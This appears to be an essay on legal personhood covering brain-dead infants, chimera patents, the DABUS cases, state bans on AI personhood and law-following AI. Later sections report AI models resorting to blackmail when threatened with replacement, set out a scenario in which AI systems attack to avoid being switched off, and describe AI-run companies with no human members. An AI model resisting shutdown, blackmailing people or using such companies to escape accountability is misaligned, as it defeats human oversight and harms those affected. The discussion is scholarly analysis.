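Theresa had part of a brain, and that part kept her breathing, so the *Los Angeles Times* column was wrong to object that "You either have a brain or you don't." Doctors already declare some patients dead while the hypothalamus still works, which is a better objection, but those patients cannot breathe without a machine. To count Theresa as dead, the court would have had to treat permanent unconsciousness as death. That rule would also have applied to adults in a permanent vegetative state, many of whom breathe unaided for years. The lack of consensus was therefore a good reason for a court to leave the definition unchanged, though a legislature might reasonably have made a narrow exception for organ donation.

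### Keeping the definition and changing another rule

Both courts accepted that a child born to a human mother was alive and had the law's protection, then decided the hard question under a different rule. The English court relied on a defence to murder, and the Florida court on the rule about when judges may change the common law. New York's highest court later did something similar in *Jorgensen*, the case of the pregnant driver.

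This approach is sensible because it is easier to limit an exception than a definition. If Ward had held that Mary was not a person, neither the surgeons nor the imaginary intruder would have needed a defence. Under his ruling, the doctors still had to give Mary nursing care and spare her pain until she died. Similarly, declaring Theresa dead could have affected everything that depends on being alive, including her right to treatment and her ability to inherit.

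The exception the English judges made for Jodie would not have helped Theresa's parents. Ward required that the child whose life would be ended be causing the other's death. Theresa was not causing the deaths of the children who needed organs, even if hers could have saved several of them.

Two or three cases are thin evidence for a general tendency, and in the most famous of them every party conceded that the child was a person. The tendency is also modern, since the "monster" rule denied personhood to children of human mothers, and Spain's Civil Code denied it to some newborns until 2011. Parasitic twins are a further exception, because courts do not count them as people even though they are living human tissue and come from a human mother. The cases offer even less guidance on an animal that contains human cells, because its mother may not be human.

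### Stuart Newman's patent application

A *chimera* is an organism made of cells from two or more genetically different sources. Scientists make chimeras by adding cells from one species to an early embryo of another. In the United States, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) was the first authority to consider when such an animal would be too human, because inventors can patent some living things. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium in 1980. According to the USPTO's manual for examiners, *Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019), the office announced in 1987 that it would also consider patents on "non-human" animals, a term it did not define.

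In 1997 Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on a method of combining human embryonic cells with those of another primate. His ally was Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology. *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* (Weiss, 1998) reported that Newman had not made a creature this way and never intended to. A patent would let him stop others from using the method, and a rejection would give him a precedent against patents on living things.

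The patent office does not normally comment on pending applications. But on 1 April 1998, according to Dowie's *Gods and Monsters* (2004), the commissioner of patents, Bruce Lehman, announced that he would never approve this one and that the office would patent no half-human "monsters". The law had not adopted a more precise word for such a creature since Blackstone's time.

The office's formal reasons were more careful. BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999) quotes its finding that the claim, read as broadly as possible, "embraces a human being". Newman had not limited his claim to animals that were mostly ape, so it also covered creatures that were almost entirely human. The office issued its final rejection in February 2005. According to BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid*, officials said the decision was fairly easy because the method could have produced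 something much more human than not. By then the office had granted patents on animals with some human components, including a mouse with a human immune system. Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005) quotes John Doll, a deputy commissioner, admitting that he didn't think anyone knew how to separate humans from non-humans "in terms of crude percentages".

In 2011 Congress put the patent office's policy into a statute, which bars patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The statute does not define "human organism". Representative Dave Weldon, who had proposed the ban, explained that it would cover human embryos and fetuses but would not affect patents on animals with human genes. The USPTO manual quotes his explanation and tells examiners to reject any claim that could reasonably cover a human organism. It sets no threshold for when a partly human animal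 counts as one.

### Species and proportions

Some laws, including section 8 and Utah's ban on non-human persons, define human beings by their species. These definitions cover any child of two human parents, including Mary and Theresa. They also work when only a small part of a body comes from another species, so a patient with a transplanted pig kidney counts as human and a mouse with a human immune system does not.

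The definition is much less useful for a chimera with large numbers of both human and animal cells. Each cell is one or the other, but the statute applies to the whole organism, so a court would have to choose a test. It could count cells, ask which species gave birth to the chimera, or look at its brain or its shape. These tests can give different results for the same chimera.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, comes close to setting a proportion. It regulates "human admixed" embryos, which include embryos with both human and animal DNA in which the animal DNA is not predominant, but it gives no percentage. It also forbids placing such an embryo in a woman or an animal, or keeping it for more than 14 days. The Act is therefore meant to prevent the birth of a part-human animal, and does not define that animal's legal status.

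The proportion of human cells in an animal would be a poor test. Blood cells far outnumber brain cells, so a pig with human blood could have a higher percentage of human cells than a pig with a human brain, though most people would find the second pig much more troubling.

In *T 1553/22* (2024), a European Patent Office board of appeal refused the University of Minnesota a patent for a way to grow human blood vessels in pigs for use in surgery. The researchers planned to disable a gene that pig embryos need to form blood vessels, then add human stem cells to form them instead. The board found that the invention offended human dignity because human cells might enter the animal's brain or become its eggs or sperm, giving it "human or human-like capabilities", and the university could not rule this out.

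The university had argued that European law expressly excludes only chimeras made from cells that can grow into a complete organism, and that its stem cells could not. Platt explains in *Not Exactly Babe* that the board saw the same danger in both kinds of cell. He adds that the university did get an American patent, whose single claim covers the altered pig embryo without mentioning human cells. Applicants in the United States can therefore sometimes avoid the question of what a human organism is by leaving the human part out of the claim.

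The board's interest in an animal's capabilities resembles the Nonhuman Rights Project's argument for chimpanzees and elephants. But refusing a patent denies the inventor a monopoly on the invention, without making the animal a person or giving it any rights. Under the board's reasoning, nobody in Europe could hold a patent on a piglet born with a largely human brain, but patent law would not prevent a laboratory from owning the piglet.

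## How the law classifies AI systems

In 2020 the American patent office rejected two applications because the named inventor was not a human being. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, had named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor on both, one for a food container with fractal walls and the other for a flashing emergency light. The office had earlier rejected Stuart Newman's application because his invention might have included a human being.

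No American court has recognised an AI system as a legal person. Judges have mostly interpreted narrower words, such as "individual" and "author", and several state legislatures have pre-emptively ruled out AI personhood.

### Thaler v. Vidal

Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on two devices, which he wanted to own himself as the owner of an AI system called DABUS. A patent application has to name an inventor, and he named DABUS because he maintained that no human being had invented either device. The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, but does not define "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that the word means a human being.

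Judge Leonard Stark relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that victims could not sue organisations under a statute that makes an "individual" liable for torture. The Court reasoned that "individual" ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found no such indication in the Patent Act, which refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself". Thaler pointed to a section that offers patents to "whoever" invents something, but Stark answered that the section still depends on the Act's definition of an inventor.

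The ruling is convincing, but it has limited bearing on the debate over personhood. American courts had already held that companies cannot be inventors, although companies are legal persons and own many patents. DABUS would still not have been an individual if Congress had made it a legal person, so Thaler would still have lost.

Thaler had mixed results abroad. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves one. In Australia the same year, Justice Jonathan Beach accepted DABUS as an inventor, reasoning that "inventor" is a noun like "dishwasher", which can refer to a person or a machine. Five appeal judges overturned his decision in 2022, and Britain's Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in 2023.

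The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's patent case in April 2023. Judge Stark's opinion for the appeals court had left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI system's help. In November 2025 the patent office told its examiners to treat AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and to ask whether a human being conceived the invention. If a chemist only recognises that a molecule proposed by an AI system is useful, there may be no one she can truthfully name as the inventor.

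### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) Judge Patricia Millett of the federal appeals court in Washington inferred the meaning from the rest of the Act, much as Justice Souter had done with "person" in *Rowland*.

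Copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse and children. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. The Act mentions machines repeatedly, but always as things that people use. Millett concluded that a human being must originally create the work.

Not all of these signs are strong. A childless person can be an author, as Millett accepted. The Act also sets a fixed term for works employees create in their jobs, and the legal author of such a work is often a company, which has no natural lifespan. Thaler relied on that rule and argued that he was in effect the machine's employer. Millett replied that the Act only "considers" the employer the author, so the creator is still a human employee. This answers the point about companies, and the signs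 are more persuasive together than separately.

Thaler argued on appeal that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. Millett would not consider this argument, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture on its own. The case therefore does not settle how much a person must contribute to an image made with AI to count as its author. Millett also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so Congress may be free to change the rule. In March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal.

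### States that have ruled out personhood

The first state laws of this kind dealt with nature rather than computers. Ohio passed one in 2019, while the farm business's suit over the Lake Erie Bill of Rights was still in court. Florida passed a law in 2020 that stops local governments from granting rights to any part of the natural environment. Voters in Orange County, which includes Orlando, still approved rights for their waterways that November. A campaigner sued a developer on behalf of two lakes and other waters, but a judge dismissed the case in 2022 because state law overrode the county's measure.

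Idaho's one-sentence 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, as well as to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against “Nature Rights”* (2024) counts Utah as the fourth state to restrict rights in this way, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho. It omits North Dakota, which in 2023 excluded almost the same things as Idaho from its general definition of "person".

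| State | Year | What the law does | AI | Animals | Rivers and lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2019 | Bars nature and ecosystems from suing | No | Not by name | Yes |
| Florida | 2020 | Stops local governments from granting rights to nature | No | Yes | Yes |
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Narrows the definition of "person" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
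| Utah | 2024 | Forbids courts, legislators and agencies to grant or recognise personhood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Narrows the definition of "person" | Yes | No | No |

Legislators in Ohio and Oklahoma have proposed similar measures. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and hold people responsible for harm the systems cause. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard filed a shorter bill against AI personhood, House Bill 3546, for the 2026 session.

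### Utah's list

Efforts to win personhood for animals and rivers prompted Utah's law. Its sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, cited the campaign for Happy the elephant and a Brazilian town that had used personhood to protect a river. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that local campaigners opposed the bill because personhood might have helped them get water to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The House approved the bill by 58 votes to 11 and the Senate by 19 to 6. The law took effect on 1 May 2024.

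The Utah Code forbids any "governmental entity" to grant legal personhood to artificial intelligence or to recognise it as a legal person. For this purpose, the term includes courts, the state legislature, local councils and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The ban also covers inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being".

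The same chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Species are among the narrowest groups in biological classification. The broadest are domains, of which biologists usually recognise three. Two contain only single-celled organisms, such as bacteria, and the third, the eukaryotes, contains all animals, plants and fungi, including human beings.

The eleventh class therefore has two possible meanings. If "that is not a human being" describes the member, the clause covers every living thing except people. The drafters surely intended this meaning, but it makes the separate entries for plants and nonhuman animals unnecessary. If the phrase describes the domain, the clause covers people too, because every person belongs to a domain and no domain is a human being. Courts avoid absurd results, so a judge is unlikely to decide that the clause denies personhood to Utah's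 residents. The words "any other" are also careless, because they imply that weather and artificial intelligence belong to a taxonomic domain. "Any living thing that is not a human being" would have avoided both the ambiguity and this implication.

The list omits companies, although they are not members of *Homo sapiens* either. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, Brooks would not tell a reporter whether companies should lose their personhood, but said that his bill was meant "to define personhood as a human being". The text instead defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". That phrase makes sense only if some persons are not human, so Utah's companies almost certainly keep their personhood.

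A harder question is whether Utah's definition of legal personhood means all of a person's rights or any one of them. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues that anything with a single right is a legal person, which is a broad version of the Orthodox View. On that reading, the law would stop courts from enforcing pet trusts, which Utah allows. On Kurki's Bundle Theory, a cat with a trust fund is still not a person, so the trust is unaffected. Kurki's theory fits the statute better, since the statute refers to "rights and obligations" and a cat has no obligations. It also leaves a loophole, because a court could perhaps give an elephant a right to leave a zoo without granting it legal personhood.

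The drafters defined "body of water" and "land" but not "artificial intelligence", although people are much more likely to dispute what counts as AI than what counts as a lake.

### The suit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project sued in January 2025, together with a Utah lawyer, Joel Ban. Their complaint relies on four clauses of the state constitution:

- **Separation of powers and judicial function.** Two of the clauses protect the role of the courts, which the plaintiffs say includes developing the common law on who has rights.
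- **Irrevocable privileges.** The constitution forbids laws that grant these permanently, and the plaintiffs argue that the ban binds future legislatures.
- **Open courts.** Every person must have a remedy for an injury, and the plaintiffs argue that the law removes the remedy for a misused pet trust.

The Utah Attorney General's Office (2025), in *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, answered that the plaintiffs had no standing because the law had not injured them. Utah courts had sometimes heard uninjured plaintiffs on issues of public importance, but the legislature had just abolished that exception, effective 7 May 2025. The office added that somebody in a real dispute over a pet trust would be a better plaintiff. It also argued that the law could not be invalid in every case, since the state may surely refuse to let an ant marry an aardvark.

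On the main constitutional issue, the office relied on a 2019 decision in which Utah's Supreme Court held that the legislature may override common-law rules. That decision probably defeats the claim about the courts' powers. But the office limited its argument to the common law, so a Utah court could presumably still recognise a right for an animal or an AI system if it found that right in the constitution.

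The complaint is also weak on future legislatures because, as the state pointed out, they can amend or repeal the law. A later Act making the Great Salt Lake a person would contradict the 2024 law, and courts normally give effect to the later and more specific statute. The ban therefore restrains judges, councils and agencies, but hardly restrains the legislature.

Davis (2025), in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, stresses that the plaintiffs asked the court to strike down the whole law and did not ask it to decide whether any animal has rights. Striking down the law would also remove its ban on AI personhood, so a forum post, *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences*, calls the suit the first substantial American court battle over whether AI models can be legal persons. The case was still pending in November 2025, according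 to the State Bar of Michigan's *Animal Law Section Newsletter* (2025). The Project's end-of-year email to supporters, *The future of justice is not just for humans* (2025), listed the suit among its work but did not report a ruling.

### Tennessee's definition

Tennessee's law deals only with machines. Its sponsors worried about robots as chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The state's code already defined "person" to include companies and associations. As first filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) excluded AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and all other machines from that definition.

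The draft also defined three other terms, and each definition had a problem. "Human being" expressly included embryos and fetuses from fertilisation, which could have affected statutes unrelated to computers. "Natural person" meant a living member of the same species but did not mention the unborn, so a court might have inferred that a fetus was a human being but not a natural person. "Life" was defined as the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, which left the position of plants unclear.

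The enacted law probably omits these definitions. Its official caption "as enacted", as given by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, mentions only the exclusion of AI and machines from "person". LegiList's *SB 837* still lists the other definitions in its summary of the final bill, but that summary closely follows the original draft, so the caption is more likely to be right. The Senate passed the bill on 6 April 2026 and the House two days later, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April.

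If the caption is accurate, Tennessee's law is simpler than Utah's. It changes how people read "person" in the state's code and prohibits nothing. Tennessee's general definitions also do not apply when the context requires another meaning, and the same is true of the federal Dictionary Act's. The law does not prevent a Tennessee judge from considering a petition on behalf of an elephant.

AI systems are also excluded when "person" means whoever must obey a rule. If a statute forbids any "person" to practise medicine without a licence, a chatbot that gives medical advice cannot break it, but the company that runs the chatbot can. Some scholars have proposed giving AI systems duties without making them persons.

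### A party to hold liable

Some supporters of AI personhood want people to be able to sue an AI system for harm it causes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons" and making them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, a statement by an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, defends the idea, arguing that "someone or something needs to be accountable" when a machine acts autonomously.

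That is true, but it doesn't follow that the machine should be the one. Suppose a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian. If the robot is a legal person with no money, her right to sue it is worthless, as it would be against a company that cannot pay. If the robot is liable instead of its owner, she is worse off than if she could sue the owner. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) centres its case on the comparison with companies, arguing that the rich have used corporate personhood to escape accountability and that technology investors would use robots in the same way.

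A legislature could protect a pedestrian injured by a robot without making the robot a legal person. It could require insurance for each robot or keep the owner liable. Many countries already require insurance for cars, which are not legal persons. The European Parliament changed its position in 2020, when it recommended making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Moral status

Other supporters are concerned for the AI systems themselves. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, names the Sentience Institute, the AI Rights Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights as groups that have promoted AI personhood or something close to it. If an AI system could suffer, it would have an interest in not suffering, and on the interest theory it could have a claim-right against cruelty. Such a right would not by itself make the system a person, since cruelty laws protect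 farm animals without making them persons.

There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer. The laws in Idaho and Utah do not depend on one, and they would apply even to an AI system that everyone accepted was conscious. They resemble Judge Bentley's ruling on the Colorado elephants in this respect. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, still expects courts to face the question. In an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, she points out that the boundaries of personhood have changed before, and that judges will have to weigh competing claims of harm, agency and responsibility.

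Many arguments for AI personhood use companies as a precedent. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, criticizes the idea but thinks lawyers could make a plausible case by analogy with corporate rights. The analogy works best on the fiction account, which holds that a company is a person merely because a legislature made it one, since a legislature can do the same for software. It works badly on the aggregate account, which the Supreme Court used in *Hobby Lobby*, because on that account a company's rights protect the human beings behind it. An AI system has developers and users, but they already have rights of their own.

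*Tool or Colleague?* opposes AI personhood and criticizes its supporters for reusing a formal argument that others have made for companies, fetuses, animals and trees. The criticism is fair, because the argument shows that the law *can* make almost anything a person, which Dewey explained a century ago, but gives no reason to do so in a particular case.

It is also harder to say what counts as one AI system than what counts as one company or one elephant. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and can delete or alter them. A law that made "the AI system" a person would have to specify whether that meant the model, each running copy or each conversation. If each copy were a person, anyone with enough computers could create many new right-holders in an afternoon. Companies are easier to tell apart because each has its own entry in a register, although registering many of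 them is also cheap.

### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for AI rights on the basis of human safety rather than liability or suffering. They expect companies to build AI systems that match human abilities and pursue long-term goals, and they think these goals will conflict with ours by default. Under current law, such a system would be property, so its owner could take everything it produced and switch it off. The system would therefore lose little by attacking. People would know this and have a reason to disable it first, which would give it a further reason to act before they did.

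*AI Rights for Human Safety* compares the relationship between humans and AI systems to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A general promise of peace would not help much, since neither side could trust it. The paper proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. A human being and an AI system could then begin with small exchanges that a court would enforce. If each expected to gain from many more exchanges, both would have something to lose by fighting. The paper treats these rights as the foundation for any further regulation of AI systems, because a fine does little to deter a system that cannot own anything.

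Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI personhood depends on a balance of power, because trade keeps the peace only while each side gains more from trading than from taking what the other has. If AI systems became far more capable than people, they might no longer need our labour or our courts. By then, property rights would have let them legally acquire wealth, along with the computers and influence it can buy. Opponents who fear a loss of control could object that the proposal gives a dangerous system resources in return for good behaviour that nobody can guarantee. Salib and Goldstein could answer that treating such a system as property does not guarantee good behaviour either. Their proposal is much more attractive if we have already built AI systems whose goals differ from ours than if we can still avoid building them.

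### Companies with no human members

An AI system may not need a new law to gain most of what Salib and Goldstein propose. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that someone could give software the practical benefits of personhood through an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of American company whose owners are called members. It would take three steps:

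1. A human founder registers an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, which requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder leaves, and nobody replaces her.

A company controlled by an AI system would still be a legal person. It could own a bank account, hire people and sue them, although the AI system itself would have no rights. An LLC suits this arrangement because it does not need a board, whereas a Delaware corporation must have human directors and a British company needs at least one. The registrar would probably not notice that an AI system was in control, since the form that creates an LLC in Delaware does not require the members' names.

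The third step is the doubtful one, because under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, since the statute does not list it among the rules that such an agreement cannot change. Critics can respond that an operating agreement is by definition an agreement among members, and that it is odd for one to continue when there are none. Delaware law also dissolves an LLC that has lost its last member unless a new member joins in time.

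Bayern suggested another way to reach the same result. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, since the law generally lets one company be a member of another, but neither has a human owner. This version is harder to challenge on the wording of the statutes, though a judge might still regard it as a sham.

Bayern considered such companies potentially useful. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in 2018 that they would be dangerous because the threat of prison would not deter a company run by an algorithm from committing crimes. Creditors and courts could still seize its assets, but they would have no owner or director to question. LoPucki also doubted that one state could solve the problem, since founders can register a company wherever the law is most convenient and do business elsewhere.

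At least one government favours the general idea. Brakel reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

The state bans do not clearly prevent any of this. Tennessee excludes software from the word "person" but includes companies in the same definition, and does not require a company to have human members. Utah forbids its courts to recognise personhood "in artificial intelligence", a term it does not define, and a court that let an AI-run LLC sue would be recognising the personhood of the LLC rather than the AI. A judge might look past the legal form, as the Supreme Court did in *Omaha Tribe* when it refused to let squatters avoid a burden of proof by incorporating. But the simplest remedy would be to change company law, where a legislature could require every LLC to have at least one human being who is responsible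 for it.

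## What an AI told to follow the law would inherit

An AI system that is not a person may still have to decide how to treat persons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, to refuse illegal actions even when their users ask for them. A law-following agent would serve its user like a loyal employee, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments using such agents, which may carry out unlawful orders that human officials would refuse.

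Most of the laws that matter here protect persons. An AI that must not kill, defraud or steal from a person has to know what counts as a person, and it would take the definition from the statutes and rulings that courts use now.

### Why law rather than values

Earlier writers on law-abiding computers usually imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to read statutes and judgments directly, look up changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They prefer an agent that follows the law to one that only obeys its user, because the latter will help a criminal user commit crimes. They also prefer law to ethical limits added by developers, because a small group of people at a technology company chooses those limits. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused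 Google of building its employees' politics into the product.

Law has a better claim to represent the public, at least in a democracy, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts interpret it. People also agree much more about where to find the law than they do about ethics, and a court can settle disputes over what the law means.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that O'Keefe co-wrote, describes a wider programme with three parts. Developers could build AI systems to obey the content of the law. They could teach the systems judges' methods of interpretation, so that a system told to "respect privacy" would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction. They could also copy legal relationships such as agency, in which a human agent must stay within the authority given and must sometimes ask when instructions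 are unclear.

The survey sensibly presents law as a minimum standard, because much harmful conduct is legal. But that standard still has to cover the right beings, and courts with the power to decide who is a person may decide differently.

### What developers' own rules provide

Some developers already refer to law in the documents that guide their models. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires the company's models to comply with applicable laws, and ranks instructions in a "chain of command" in case they conflict. Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The revised version of January 2026 no longer incorporates such texts.

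These provisions give a model little help in deciding who counts as a person or human being. A rule about applicable laws adopts whatever meaning "person" has in those laws. The Universal Declaration does not define "human being". *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the revised constitution's description of advanced AI systems as "non-human entities". That phrase describes what the systems are but leaves their legal status open.

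Legal categories also enter AI systems through safety filters. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that screens the text going into and out of other models, sorts hazards into types that include violent crime and defamation. The possible victims differ by type, since a company can sue for defamation but can't be a murder victim. A filter built on these categories therefore applies more than one definition of a victim, even before it has to classify harm to an animal such as an elephant.

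### The law-grounding problem

An AI agent can follow the law only if laws apply to it, and hardly any currently do. If a chatbot cheats a pensioner, fraud law may apply to its user or the company that runs it, but the chatbot has not broken any legal duty because it has none. O'Keefe (2025) calls this the law-grounding problem in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* and compares telling an AI agent to follow the law with telling a cow to do so.

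One solution is for lawyers to adopt the fiction that an agent has broken the law whenever a human being would have broken it by doing the same thing. People already talk this way when they accuse a chatbot of copyright infringement. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use similar wording to describe the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human".

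The fiction is easy to adopt, but O'Keefe doubts it will last. An agent may soon copy itself, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human being doing the same. A human being also could not break a law written only for AI agents. And the ordinary rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs applies only if the employee breached a real duty.

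O'Keefe therefore prefers to give agents actual duties. In *Law-Following AI*, he and his colleagues propose making them *legal actors*, which means the law would have to treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it any rights. They argue that a knife is not to blame for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive a murder coming and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Many crimes require intent, and courts could infer an agent's intent from its behaviour, as juries do with people.

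Whether a legal actor differs from a legal person depends on the theory of personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a person has both rights and duties, but under the broadest version of the Orthodox View, a single duty would make the agent a person. The Bundle Theory fits the proposal better because it treats legal responsibility as only one of many incidents of personhood. Utah's ban on AI personhood would probably allow the proposal, since the ban refers to "rights and obligations" together.

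The proposal for law-following AI supports separating rights from duties with a list of beings that the law protects without imposing an adult's duties on them, including children, comatose patients, fetuses, corpses and features of the environment. Some scholars call these "quasi-persons". The term fits the Whanganui River badly, because New Zealand's Parliament gave Te Awa Tupua, the legal entity that includes the river, all the duties and liabilities of a legal person. Even the proposal's account of who counts as a legal person therefore differs from one of the statutes that a law-following agent would have to obey.

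Both solutions also address only who must obey the law. An agent with a duty not to steal still needs to know whose property it must leave alone.

### Hernandez Delgado's criticism

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts the idea of legal actors and argues that similar entities already exist. Spanish law has "entities without legal personality", such as investment funds and the communities formed by owners of flats. Britain has authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund. These entities have their own tax identity and a separate pool of assets, and a regulator must approve the funds before they operate. An AI agent could have a similar pool, perhaps money set aside for its computing costs, from which a court could order compensation. This would help the pedestrian whose claim against a robot with no money would otherwise be worthless.

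The comparison is useful for working out how to collect damages, but it is weaker evidence that an entity can have duties without rights. An entity that has its own assets and can go to court already has several of Kurki's incidents, and is closer to a company than to one with only duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe.

Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful that law is a better target than values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to work out what each law is for, which requires the moral and social judgement that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

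This objection is only partly right. In *Omaha Tribe*, the Supreme Court could find the statute's purpose, protecting Indian land, without a general theory of justice. But the purpose of a definition of "person" is often itself in dispute. In Happy's case, DiFiore and Wilson disagreed about the purpose of habeas corpus, and no reading of that purpose is neutral enough to satisfy both.

Hernandez Delgado also sees no reason to think that making an AI obey the law is technically easier than making it obey any other standard. Anthropic researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and gave them a reason to misbehave, such as a threat of replacement. Models from every major developer resorted to blackmail, spying or something similar in at least some runs, and direct instructions not to do so only partly prevented it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the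 law by default. This difficulty does not affect their argument about legitimacy, which concerns which rules an agent should follow rather than how to make it follow them.

### Harm no person, and obey local law

Suppose a developer tells an agent to harm no person and to obey the law of the place where it acts. The agent takes the meaning of "person" from that law. The table applies both instructions to six situations, using the rulings and statutes described in earlier sections.

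| Entity and place | Proposed action | Legal person? | "Harm no person" | "Obey local law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company, United States | Undercut its prices | Yes, for most business purposes | Forbids it, if losing money is harm | Normally allows it |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Discharge waste under an existing permit | Yes, by statute | Forbids it, if pollution is harm | Allows it within the permit |
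| Happy, New York | Keep her in the zoo | Not for habeas corpus | No objection | Allows it, but forbids cruelty |
| Brain-dead patient, California | Switch off the ventilator | No, legally dead | No objection | Allows it after relatives have had a short time to gather |
| The same patient, New Jersey, with a religious objection | Switch off the ventilator | Yes, legally alive | Forbids it | Forbids it, possibly as homicide |
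| Another AI system, United States | Delete it | No | No objection | Allows the owner to delete it, but not a stranger |

The word "harm" causes a problem when the legal person is a company. A shop that cuts its prices may drive a competing company out of business. If "harm" has its ordinary meaning, an agent told not to harm persons cannot take part in normal competition. If it means only what the law treats as a wrong, that instruction adds nothing to the instruction to follow the law. The river raises the same problem, since the New Zealand Act makes it a person but preserves existing permits to pollute it.

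Happy's case decided only that she is not a person for the purpose of habeas corpus. The agent has to decide for itself whether that also excludes her from the persons it must not harm. If the agent decides it does, her only protection comes from the second instruction, through the law against cruelty.

To determine whether the patient is legally alive, the agent needs to know which state she is in and what her religion is. If she had moved from California to New Jersey, as Jahi McMath did, she might have a valid California death certificate even though killing her in New Jersey would be a crime.

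The AI system has no protection of its own, but its owner may have a claim against a stranger who deletes it. If the AI system controlled a company with no human members, as Bayern proposed, only the company would be a person. The agent's first instruction would then stop the agent from emptying the company's bank account, but not from deleting the AI system that ran the company.

### Conflict, silence and power

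An agent that relies on these answers faces four problems. The meaning of "person" changes with the purpose of a rule, definitions differ from place to place, the law does not cover some cases, and whoever holds power can change the definition. The first needs a separate discussion because it is not obviously a fault.

Courts already have rules for choosing which law applies when the laws of different places conflict. Kolt and colleagues list several options for an AI system, including the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the affected people live. For a patient on a ventilator, the obvious choice is the state she is in. The location of the servers would be a bad test, because a company could change who counted as alive by moving its computers. The choice is harder for an agent in California that manages investments in a New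 Zealand power company. Its decisions may affect a river that is a legal person in New Zealand but would not be one in California.

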